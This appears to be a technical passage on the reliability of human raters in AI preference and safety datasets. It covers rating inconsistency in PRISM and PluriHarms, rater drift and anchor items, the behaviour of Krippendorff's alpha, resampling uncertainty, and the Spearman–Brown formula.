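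PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings instead. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

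### How much inconsistency is there?

These examples show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how common they are. The 44 PRISM cases were at least 15 points apart because the researchers selected them that way. Of 683 pairs of scores with very similar prompts, 136 differed by that much. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses, and 44 of the 65 came from the same model. In the other 71 of the 136, people gave different scores to different responses, as the task required.

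The same problem probably affects the more striking finding that the typical PRISM rater gave inconsistent scores on 56.4% of similar-prompt pairs. In a robustness check, the paper reports 43,933 such pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, each of which began with up to four models answering the same prompt, and those opening answers alone could make 48,000 pairs. Most of the supposed inconsistency may therefore be people preferring one model's answer to another's.

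Even the 44 identical cases may not all be repeated tests. After the opening answers, PRISM showed raters two responses at a time from the model they had scored highest, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. In one case, a person gave 100 and 50 to the same reply, which acknowledges the user's thanks and mentions "better investing your money". A reply this specific is more likely to have appeared twice on one screen than in two separate conversations. A person who sees the same text twice might mark down the second copy for adding nothing. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could be a considered judgment or a slider that someone left in the middle. (The three scores for the "Hello" reply can't all come from one screen, but the greeting might have been welcome at the start of a conversation and irritating later on.)

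The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used generic content as one of their signs of a non-attitude. They acknowledge that the sorting required judgment, and that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce identical scores.

The analysis of PluriHarms used a similarity threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.90, which yielded seven pairs of prompts. Only three of these were judged equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, so consistent raters should often have scored the two differently. The overall figure of 35.7% of similar pairs receiving inconsistent scores includes these expected differences. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent either, since "ignoring alarms" sounds like sabotage, while "maximize reactor power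 output" could come from an overconfident engineer.

### Are consistent raters just strict?

The strongest challenge to the random-error view is that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. But the measure of consistency here doesn't come from repeated questions. The researchers had AI models sort the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance they would expect from equally large random sets of that person's scores:

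$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same size}}$$

Dividing by the overall variance stops a rater from looking consistent merely by using a narrow range of scores, but the result still depends on how strict the rater is. Suppose 30 of the 150 prompts are plainly harmless and belong to no theme. A strict rater gives them 0 and gives the other 120 prompts 100. A permissive rater gives 100 to only the 30 worst prompts, spread evenly over the themes, and 0 to everything else. Both apply a fixed rule without error, and both have an overall variance of 1,600. The strict rater's scores don't vary within themes, so the inconsistency is 0. The permissive rater's scores have a within-theme variance of 1,875, which gives an inconsistency of 1.17, worse than random.

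A link between "consistency" and high scores can therefore appear even when everyone is perfectly consistent. PluriHarms makes this more likely because Li and colleagues generated prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to extreme, for each starting topic. A thoughtful rater should give different scores to a question about avoiding self-harm and a request for methods. The measure can't rule out that strictness explains the whole 13.2 points, though this doesn't prove that it does.

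The effect of filtering on majority labels is also smaller than the 18.6% of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues report. According to their appendix, the verdict of five randomly drawn raters changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the draw was limited to the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when it was limited to the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The dataset also deliberately concentrates on borderline prompts, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels of harm. When average scores are close to the cut-off of 50, even removing raters at random would flip some verdicts.

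### Three replies

Defenders of the random-error view can accept that some answers are unstable but argue that richer statistical models can account for the instability, for example by giving each rater or item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four types need different treatment, since a non-attitude carries no information while a constructed preference carries some information about a particular wording. They are right that the treatment should differ, but a model could in principle include a class of raters with no preference. In practice, one answer per rater and item rarely contains enough information to tell the classes apart.

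Inattention is a simpler explanation. Someone who gives a high score to a reply that only repeats the question has probably not read it. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and subject. But a person can pass an occasional check and still lose interest after rating several greetings. The scores look the same whether a rater had no opinion or wasn't paying attention, and they are equally useless for training in both cases. The remedies differ, because better pay and shorter sessions could restore attention but can't create a preference where a rater has none.

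The most important reply is that inconsistencies average out at scale, and the PluriHarms data give this some support. On two equivalent questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. Two questions about Goldman Sachs executives had identical averages. However, the averages for the reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, a gap of about 15 points that remained after averaging the scores of about 90 people.

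Averaging worked for two of the three pairs and failed where the wording pushed many people the same way. Random answers do little harm in pairwise training because they lead to equal rewards, which is correct if nobody has a preference. Shared reactions to wording are more dangerous because adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### What to do with a contested safety item

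Suppose four raters compare two responses to the request for ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government, and two prefer the refusal while two prefer the helpful answer. On the random-error view, a developer should buy more labels or discard the pair.

If the split reflects real differences, both of those choices hide them. The developer should keep all four judgments, check whether the split follows group lines, and train a model that predicts the disagreement. The developer then has to choose a policy for the assistant, and *Diverging Preferences* mentions refusing whenever any user thinks the assistant should. That policy would be safe, but the assistant would refuse almost every request involving violence in fiction, because nearly all of them will bother someone. If the raters split because they weren't sure whether the instructions covered fiction, a clearer rule about fiction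 would be better than taking a vote or predicting the distribution of judgments.

Ghafouri and colleagues would first ask whether the four raters have settled views. A developer could test this by rewording the request slightly, adding a "cannot judge" option and checking whether each rater still makes the same choice. If so, their disagreement deserves the same respect as any other difference in values. If their choices change with the wording, preserving a two-two split would mean treating an effect of the phrasing as public opinion.

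This seems the right order for safety data, even though the evidence on how often raters lack preferences has weaknesses. A distributional model trained on unstable answers will predict a wide spread, just as it would for a real moral dispute. But if unstable items are excluded, users will still make such requests, and the assistant will still have to answer or refuse. So where raters have no settled view, the developer has to write the rule and take responsibility for it.

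## Whether raters' standards change over time

A rater who contradicts an earlier score may never have had a settled view, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect, or the rater's view may have changed. Someone who scored a borderline refusal 3 for safety in the first week might score it 4 in the tenth, after weeks of reading much worse replies. Testing specialists use the term *rater drift* for a systematic change over time in a rater's severity, criteria or use of the scale. Averaging more ratings from the same week reduces random inconsistency but doesn't remove drift, because drift shifts scores in a consistent direction.

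### Kinds of drift

Most of the research on drift comes from exam marking. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, group the changes into three kinds. In *severity drift*, which they call primacy or recency, a rater becomes stricter or more lenient. In *centrality drift*, a rater's scores move toward the middle of the scale or toward the ends. In *accuracy drift*, practice makes a rater better at telling good work from bad, or fatigue makes the rater worse at it.

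They tested their detection methods on simulated ratings. The methods were useful for detecting changes in severity and centrality, especially moderate or large ones, and wrongly flagged steady raters about as often as the chosen error rate allowed. They were poor at detecting practice and fatigue effects, where the chance of catching a drifting rater exceeded one half only for very large changes. This is a problem for preference data, because a developer would most like to catch bored raters who have stopped reading properly.

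Studies of real examiners have found drift. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, a national exam for American school students. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and others changed how they used the scale. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that they drifted towards the average. Some movement of this kind would appear even if no rater changed, because a rater who looks unusually strict in one period may do so partly by chance and will tend to look more ordinary in the next. The study also tested whether telling the raters' leaders about drift would reduce it, but the comparison failed, probably because information leaked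 between leaders in the two conditions.

A fourth kind of change, *criteria drift*, matters at least as much for AI responses. A rater starts to care about different things, for instance by marking down refusals that lecture the user after ignoring the lecturing for a month. A severity model cannot represent this because it assumes that all raters judge the same quality.

### A severity that changes with time

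The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity. The usual way to allow for drift is to divide the work into periods, such as days or weeks, and give each rater *j* a separate severity in each period *t*. With one criterion and shared thresholds, the log-odds of a score of *k* over the next score down are then

$$\log\frac{P_{njtk}}{P_{njt(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \rho_{jt} - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ and $\tau_k$ are still the response's quality and the threshold for a score of *k*, and $\rho_{jt}$ is the rater's severity in that period. The same rater can now be lenient in one week and strict in another. (A simpler version adds one term per period for all raters together, which captures the average change but can't identify who moved.)

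This model can be fitted in the same way as the basic one, but the data must link periods as well as raters. The model can't separate stricter raters from worse responses unless raters judged some of the same responses in both week one and week ten, or there is some outside reason to think the two weeks' responses were equally good.

Splitting the data into periods also leaves less evidence for each estimate. If 100 linking scores pin down a rater's severity with a standard error of 0.1, ten periods of ten scores each have standard errors of about 0.32. Newer models reduce the problem by treating the severities as a chain, in which each period's value is centred on the one before:

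$$\rho_{jt} \sim \mathcal{N}(\rho_{j,t-1},\; s_j^2)$$

The quantity $s_j$ is how far rater *j*'s severity tends to move from one period to the next, and the program estimates it along with the other parameters. Suppose it is 0.2, last week's severity was known to be 0, and this week's ten scores alone suggest 0.7. The chain gives the new evidence a weight of 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.32²), or about 0.28, and so estimates a severity of about 0.2. This caution is sensible if raters change gradually. But if the developer rewrote the instructions on Monday and the rater's severity jumped to 0.7, the model will understate the jump, so the analyst should break the chain there.

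*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds two more ways a rating's position in the sequence can matter. A rater's bias can depend on the quality of the previous item, since a mediocre reply may look better right after a terrible one. The rater's ability to tell good from bad can also rise and fall smoothly over the session. One of the paper's applications uses smell ratings for which the order of presentation was recorded. Fitting such a model to a preference dataset requires the same record, plus rater IDs.

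### Why alpha can miss drift

Krippendorff's alpha compares scores that different raters gave to the same response, but doesn't account for when they gave them. Suppose Ana and Ben score four replies, with Ana's score first: (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 2). Their average squared disagreement is 0.5, and the average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 0.571. Interval alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.571, or 0.125, which is very poor.

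A month later they score four more replies of the same quality, but both have become more lenient and score two points higher. Their scores are now (4, 5), (5, 4), (5, 5) and (4, 4), and alpha for this batch is again 0.125. When the project pools all eight replies, the observed disagreement is still 0.5, but the expected disagreement rises to 2.67 because the pooled scores range from 2 to 5. Alpha rises to 0.81, above Krippendorff's higher cut-off, only because both raters' standards shifted in the same direction.

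| In the second batch | Alpha, first batch | Alpha, second batch | Alpha, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rater changes | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Both score two points higher | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.81 |
| Only Ben scores two points higher | 0.125 | −0.58 | −0.17 |

The calculation is correct. If the second four replies really had been two points better, 0.81 would fairly describe raters who distinguished good replies from bad ones quite well. When raters' scores differ in the same way from one response to another, alpha treats that as a difference in the responses themselves. Ben's drift therefore lowers alpha when he drifts alone and raises it when Ana drifts with him.

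Calculating alpha separately for each batch removes the inflation, and a pooled alpha far above every batch's own is a reason to check the average scores over time. The separate alphas don't show the shared drift, though, since alpha was 0.125 both before and after it. Correlating a rater's old and new scores for the same replies doesn't show such a shift either. If Ana adds two points to every score, the correlation is 1, so a consistency check has to use the differences between the old and new scores.

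### Repeats, anchors and direction

The simplest check for drift in a rater's standards is a hidden repeat, in which the rater judges an item again without being told. The interval has to be long enough for the rater to forget the first answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to judge how alike two AI responses were. It repeated some pairs after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and reports high stability. In preference data, reversing the order would also reveal whether a rater always picks the response on the left. The study also included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of 48 judgments gave them the highest similarity score. Such catch items test whether raters are paying attention, but they can't detect drift because the right answer is obvious by any standard.

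The percentage of repeats that get the same answer doesn't show whether a rater's standards have shifted or the rater is just inconsistent. Suppose a rater labels 80 replies safe or unsafe and changes 15 of the labels on the second pass. The repeat rate is 81% whichever way the labels change, but eight changes towards "unsafe" and seven towards "safe" look like inconsistency, while twelve towards "unsafe" and three towards "safe" look like a rater who has become stricter. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, if both kinds of change were equally likely. For twelve and three, that probability is 3.5%. The test uses only the labels that changed, so it is weak when few did. With five changes or fewer, it can't reach the usual 5% significance level even if all of them go the same way.

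In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in academic papers and mark the ones that annoyed them. They rated the items in two batches on different days. Later in each batch, each rater saw 40 of the early items again under new identifiers.

The first rater gave the same label to 76% of the repeats and the second to 84%. The first rater's changes were balanced, with three into "annoying" and four out of it. The second rater made two changes into "annoying" and none out of it, which is far too few to test. The repeats show no sign of drift within a batch. However, the second rater found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The hidden repeats could not detect this increase because each came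 from the same batch as its original. To check whether raters change between weeks, a project needs to repeat some items from one week in another.

The first rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and there is slight evidence that this rater's criteria also changed. In the first batch, sentences with "we" as their subject were about as common among the items the rater found annoying (17%) as among the acceptable ones (12%). In the second batch, they were three times as common among the annoying items (41% against 13%). The researchers analysed the first batch before the second was rated, which may have taught the rater what to look for. But they scanned around 640 grammatical patterns, so a few differences like this could be due to chance.

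Comparing rates between batches worked here because both batches were random samples from the same fixed collection of papers. Preference data usually doesn't come from a fixed collection, because developers retrain the assistant between rounds, so the replies in week ten come from a different model than the replies in week one. If the average safety score rises from 3.2 to 3.9, the assistant may have improved or the raters may have become more lenient. Ziegler and colleagues faced this ambiguity at OpenAI when scores drifted while the model's output was changing.

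The standard way to separate changes in raters' standards from changes in the assistant is to use anchor items, which are old replies that the project keeps unchanged and mixes into every batch. If the assistant's average score rises by 0.7 points while the anchors' average rises from 3.0 to 3.5, the raters account for about 0.5 points of the increase and the assistant for about 0.2. Anchors also work for raters who join late and have no earlier judgments to repeat. The number of anchors needed to measure one rater's change is about the same as the number of shared replies needed to compare two raters.

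Subtracting the change in anchor ratings assumes that raters' standards have shifted by the same amount on the new replies as on the anchors. A rater who has become stricter only about medical advice will look steady on anchors about video games, so the anchors should cover each kind of reply and the whole range of quality. Raters also begin to recognise anchors they have seen many times. Drawing a fresh random sample for each batch from a large reserve of old replies avoids this, but makes the comparison noisier.

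In safety work, raters' standards may also shift because unsafe replies become rarer as assistants improve. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some of the older, mostly inoffensive sentences in their second batch because the share of a category in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. A safety rater who used to see ten dangerous replies a day and now sees one might start to call milder replies dangerous. Anchors would reveal this change, which researchers could otherwise easily mistake for a lack of improvement in the assistant.

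### What drift does to pairwise choices

Severity drift, like severity itself, mostly cancels out in pairwise choices, which is an advantage in a long project. It can still affect labels such as "much better", because a rater's threshold for "much" can change.

When raters become less accurate, their choices become more random. If a rater's discrimination halves, so does the reward difference that best fits their choices. For example, if the rater used to get a pair right 88% of the time, the fitted difference falls from 2 to 1 and accuracy falls to 73%. The two replies keep the same order, but each label in later batches gives the reward model less information.

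Criteria drift can reverse which response raters prefer. In the serial killer example, if raters come to put more weight on helpfulness during a project, the share of choices favouring the refusal might fall from 90% in the first half to 30% in the second. The reward difference that fits the data would then change from 2.2 in favour of the refusal to 0.85 against it. A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on both halves would fit the combined 60% preference with a difference of 0.4 in favour of the refusal, which doesn't reflect the raters' standards in either half.

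Changes in raters' standards are harder to detect when batches come from different versions of the assistant. Raters usually compare two replies from the same round, so nothing directly links a choice in week one with a choice in week ten. If refusals win less often, raters may have become more permissive, or the newer assistant may refuse in a more irritating way. Repeating the same pairs of replies across rounds, as anchor pairs, and testing whether the choices that change mostly shift in one direction would separate the two explanations.

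### Three raters over seven batches

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent record of agreement falling during a project, in this case for sentiment labels. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana that all three spoke natively. They labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They first practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500.

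Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop was from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as excellent on the usual verbal scale for this coefficient. With five labels, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one in five, whatever labels the raters actually use. Because that level is fixed, the overall figure is the average over all the tweets. Pooling the batches therefore hid the decline, but it couldn't create spurious agreement as it did for Ana and Ben.

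The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three people labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Raw agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that future projects have raters finish each batch within a set time window.

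Another possible explanation for the 0.98 is that the students talked to each other while labelling. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 during the project, so for all three students to label the same tweet within a minute, they had to be only a handful of tweets apart. This happened for a quarter of the dataset. People who start work when it suits them would seldom coincide so closely, so the students must often have worked at the same time and at nearly the same pace, perhaps in the same room. The study describes the work as independent, and the labelling tool hid each student's labels from the others, but it couldn't stop them from talking. Agreement also drops from 98% to 84% as soon as the gap exceeds a minute, then doesn't change at all between an hour and a day. Changes in standards or energy levels don't usually cause such a large drop within a few minutes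 and no further change over the rest of the day.

None of this proves that the students conferred. The same-minute tweets may have come mainly from the early batches, when the training was fresh and the average gap was less than a day (by the seventh batch it was more than 20 days). Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would help to tell the two explanations apart. But agreement of 0.98 is not evidence that the students rated independently. If they did confer, the early figures were inflated, and some of the apparent decline is disagreement that conferring had hidden. In that case, scheduling raters to work side by side would raise kappa and make it less informative.

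The case for fatigue is suggestive. Two of the students produced longer runs of the same label in later batches, and average run length across the three rose from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9. But a fully attentive rater also produces runs. If tweets arrive in random order and $p_k$ is the share of each label, the expected run length is

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k p_k^2}$$

For the mix of labels in the finished dataset, the expected average run length is about 1.6. It would be 2.0 if positive tweets became scarce and the rest were split evenly between negative and neutral. Longer runs can therefore mean that a student has stopped paying attention, that the tweets have changed, or that the student has moved the line between negative and neutral, which was by far the most common source of disagreement.

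Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that the tweets didn't get harder, because agreement was about the same for long and short tweets and didn't depend on how confidently software identified the language. But neither tweet length nor the software's confidence measures irony or indirect criticism, which they name as the main source of difficulty. The later batches also coincided with exams and end-of-term deadlines. The raters never judged any tweet twice and there were no anchors, so the study can't establish whether each student's standards changed, or in which direction. Agreement fell by a large amount, and drift is one of several possible causes.

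### Changes within an hour and after three days

Drift can also happen within a single sitting. For *CIFAR-10H*, 2,571 online workers each labeled 200 small photographs. The correct labels are known, so each worker's accuracy can be tracked through the session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one worker who improved at the start, was nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose this worker and two others because their records showed clear patterns. But workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, or about ten mistakes in 200 images, and even a steady worker's mistakes will sometimes bunch together by chance. These cases suggest what drift might look like, but they don't show how common it is.

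*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small study of whether people's preferences between AI responses change over three days. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer used stored facts about them and the other didn't. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
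|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals are not from the study, and they treat the 75 repeats as independent. The repeats came from only ten people, some of whom are probably more consistent than others, so the true uncertainty is larger. If repeats from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 75 are equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the overall interval widens to 53–80%.

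Even in the upper part of that range, participants often changed their minds. The figure is somewhat further from chance than it looks, though, because participants could also call the two responses about the same, and a tie on the repeat counts as inconsistent. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. A person who answered at random with that share of ties would pick the original response again only 41% of the time.

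The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too inconsistent, and tested their reward models only on strong ones. Strong preferences could plausibly be more stable over time, but these data are weak evidence for that, because the gap of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −7 to +37.

The study measures instability, which may have nothing to do with drift. Participants' standards would have changed if they had moved as a group towards or away from the answers that used their personal details, but they may only have wavered, with changes in both directions cancelling out. The published table doesn't show which happened. The study also concerned personal convenience, and participants' views about whether an assistant should bring up their job may be more or less stable than their views about whether it should explain how to pick a lock.

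### Could strain move many raters together?

Drift would be most worrying if many raters shared it, because agreement checks would count it as reliability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that psychological strain could cause such drift. They suggest that people who work for long periods in distressing conditions come to favour responses that immediately acknowledge emotions, validate unconditionally, and delay any redirection towards practical help. An assistant trained on these raters' choices would respond this way more often, particularly when users are in distress.

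Distressing material might affect raters' preferences in two ways. A worker might label violent material for a safety filter in the morning and still be affected by it when comparing replies in the afternoon. Or the comparisons themselves might involve self-harm, abuse or a crisis. In the first case, preferences should vary with a rater's earlier assignments, and in the second, they should change within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

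Their mathematics shows how a small effect would get through. Let $p_0$ be the normal chance of preferring the more validating reply, $f$ the share of labels that raters give under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain changes that chance. The average preference in the data is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular response, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift. In a Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12.

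The next stage of training can magnify this error. Developers usually train the assistant to increase its reward while penalizing it for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so the error could grow by a different amount.

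Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the bias of three percentage points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say openly that they invented all of these inputs for illustration. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation, where journalists and researchers have documented repeated exposure to violent material, high quotas, insecure contracts and little support. Nobody has shown that raters of AI responses generally work in the same conditions, or that strain changes which response they prefer. A warm, validating assistant is also weak evidence of such an effect, since its developer might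 have wanted one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that it would count against their account if raters' choices stayed stable over time after adjusting for topic, model version and changes of instructions, or if data with rater IDs showed no drift within sessions. Testing their most direct prediction, that preference for validation rises with a rater's cumulative exposure, requires records that only developers and their contractors have.

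There is almost no wider evidence on drift in safety preference data. No public study seems to have given the same raters the same comparisons at intervals during a safety project. The repeated scores in PRISM show some inconsistency but weren't designed to measure change over time. Researchers who build language datasets rarely report how well raters agree with their own earlier labels, and public preference data often lacks reliable rater IDs, let alone a record of what each person had been reading that week. The exam studies make it reasonable to expect some drift, but we can't use them to estimate its size or direction for a different task, done by temporary workers on material that changes every few weeks.

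Developers could test whether raters' standards change, but a few anchor pairs wouldn't be enough to detect a shift as small as the one in the strain example. Distinguishing a 50% preference from a 53% one 80% of the time takes about 4,400 independent choices in each period. One hundred raters could provide that many by judging 44 anchor pairs each. Fewer pairs would be enough if the same people judged the same pairs both times and mostly repeated their choices. The project would need more choices if raters in the same office tended to share moods, because their choices wouldn't be independent.

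## What a small group of raters can establish

Suppose Ana and Ben compare 300 pairs of responses and agree on 72.6% of them, for an alpha of about 0.45. Both figures might have been higher or lower with different pairs or different raters. The usual confidence interval accounts only for the choice of pairs, although in a small panel the choice of raters often adds more uncertainty.

### How precise is alpha for these raters?

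For two raters and balanced pairs, alpha is about 2*P* − 1, so its standard error is twice that of the agreement rate *P*:

$$SE(\alpha) \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

With 300 pairs, Ana and Ben's alpha has a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.55. Halving the width of that interval would take 1,200 pairs.

Larger panels and Likert ratings have no such simple formula, so analysts use the bootstrap. A program draws items at random from the data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new dataset as large as the original. It calculates alpha on the new dataset, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

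Schmidt and colleagues used this method in their study of search results, in which 46 people graded, from 0 to 4, how well documents met a user's need. Alpha for a single person's grades was 0.571, with an interval of 0.535 to 0.604. The researchers resampled whole queries because documents for the same query aren't independent.

However, every resampled dataset contains the same raters. If Ana and Ben judged a million pairs, the interval would be very narrow, but we still would not know whether Cara would agree with them. Kohli (2026) gives this warning in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* about a panel of AI judges, whose interval covers only "these specific judges".

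### Would other raters agree?

Recalculating alpha with each rater left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one person. When Schmidt and colleagues did this, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single rater was responsible for the result.

That narrow range doesn't mean another 46 people would give nearly the same alpha. Each recalculation drops only about 2% of the grades, so the datasets are almost identical. Statisticians allow for this overlap with a formula called the jackknife. If $\alpha_{(-j)}$ is alpha without rater *j*, and there are *R* raters, then

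$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_j\left(\alpha_{(-j)}-\bar\alpha\right)^2}$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the *R* recalculated values. If the 46 values follow roughly a bell curve, their range implies a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.65. This is a rough estimate because it uses only the range, but it is about twice as wide as the interval from resampling queries.

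Analysts can also bootstrap the raters, resampling people as well as items and keeping each person's judgments together. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They simulated two AI models using DICES, the safety dataset in which every rater judged every conversation. One model's answers came from the same pool of human ratings as the reference, and the other's were the same except for 30% that the researchers changed at random. They then tested whether the data could show that the first model was more accurate.

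An analysis that ignores who gave each rating tends to make results look more certain than it should. In one test with 5,000 ratings, resampling individual ratings within each conversation gave a p-value of 0.019. Resampling whole people, which preserves each person's habits across conversations, raised it to 0.045. In a toxicity dataset where separate groups of raters each judged a batch of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

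A conclusion can hold for every rater even when the raters agree only moderately. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists. All four gave the AI system higher scores on average, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. They preferred it in 107 of 115 direct comparisons, with a reported p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But that p-value assumes the 115 comparisons are independent, and they came from only four people. The result is convincing for these raters but only suggestive for others, because even if raters in general were equally likely to favour the AI system or the human audiologists, all four would favour the AI system one time in 16.

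### The reliability of an average

Many projects average several raters' scores before using them, and an average is more reliable than a single score. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all raters share and an independent error. If *r* is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, then *r* is the shared part's portion of the variance and 1 − *r* is the error's portion. Averaging *k* raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

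$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and $r_k$ is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of *k* raters.

For Schmidt and colleagues' grades, *r* is 0.571, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for three raters. Schmidt and colleagues report 0.802. Most documents had three raters and a few had more, for an average of 3.1, which probably explains the small difference. The 46 raters did not all grade the same documents, so 0.802 is the reliability of an average of about three grades, regardless of which raters gave them.

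| Data | One rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, judged by new raters | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| InstructGPT training pairs | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Search documents | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The formula also gives the number of raters a project needs. For a target reliability of 0.75, this is 3(1 − *r*)/*r*, rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, uses this rule to choose how many people rate each drawing. In an earlier collection of human drawings, the correlation between two people's creativity ratings was 0.39. At that level, five raters would reach the target and eight would reach 0.84. *PainterBench* plans for 12 in case the single-rater reliability is as low as about 0.2.

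Averaging several people's ratings does not make the individual ratings more reliable. If three people rate a sample of 200 responses and one person rates each of the other 10,000, the developer can claim a reliability of 0.80 for the sample's averages but only 0.57 for the other 10,000 scores. Krippendorff's test of the instructions still depends on the single-rater figure.

### When raters make the same mistakes

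The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything raters share as correct. When raters share a mistake, as in the paracetamol example, their agreement raises *r*. The formula then predicts even higher reliability for a larger panel of similar people, although that panel would repeat the mistake.

If we know the right answers, we can measure the shared mistakes directly. Suppose each of *k* raters makes errors with a variance of *v*, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of *c*. The variance of the average error, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for AI-generated votes, adds up *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

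$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)cv}{k^2} = v\,\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}$$

Independent raters would have an average error with a variance of *v* divided by their number, so *k* correlated raters are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent ones.

| Error correlation | 3 raters are worth | 30 raters are worth | No number of raters is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
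| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

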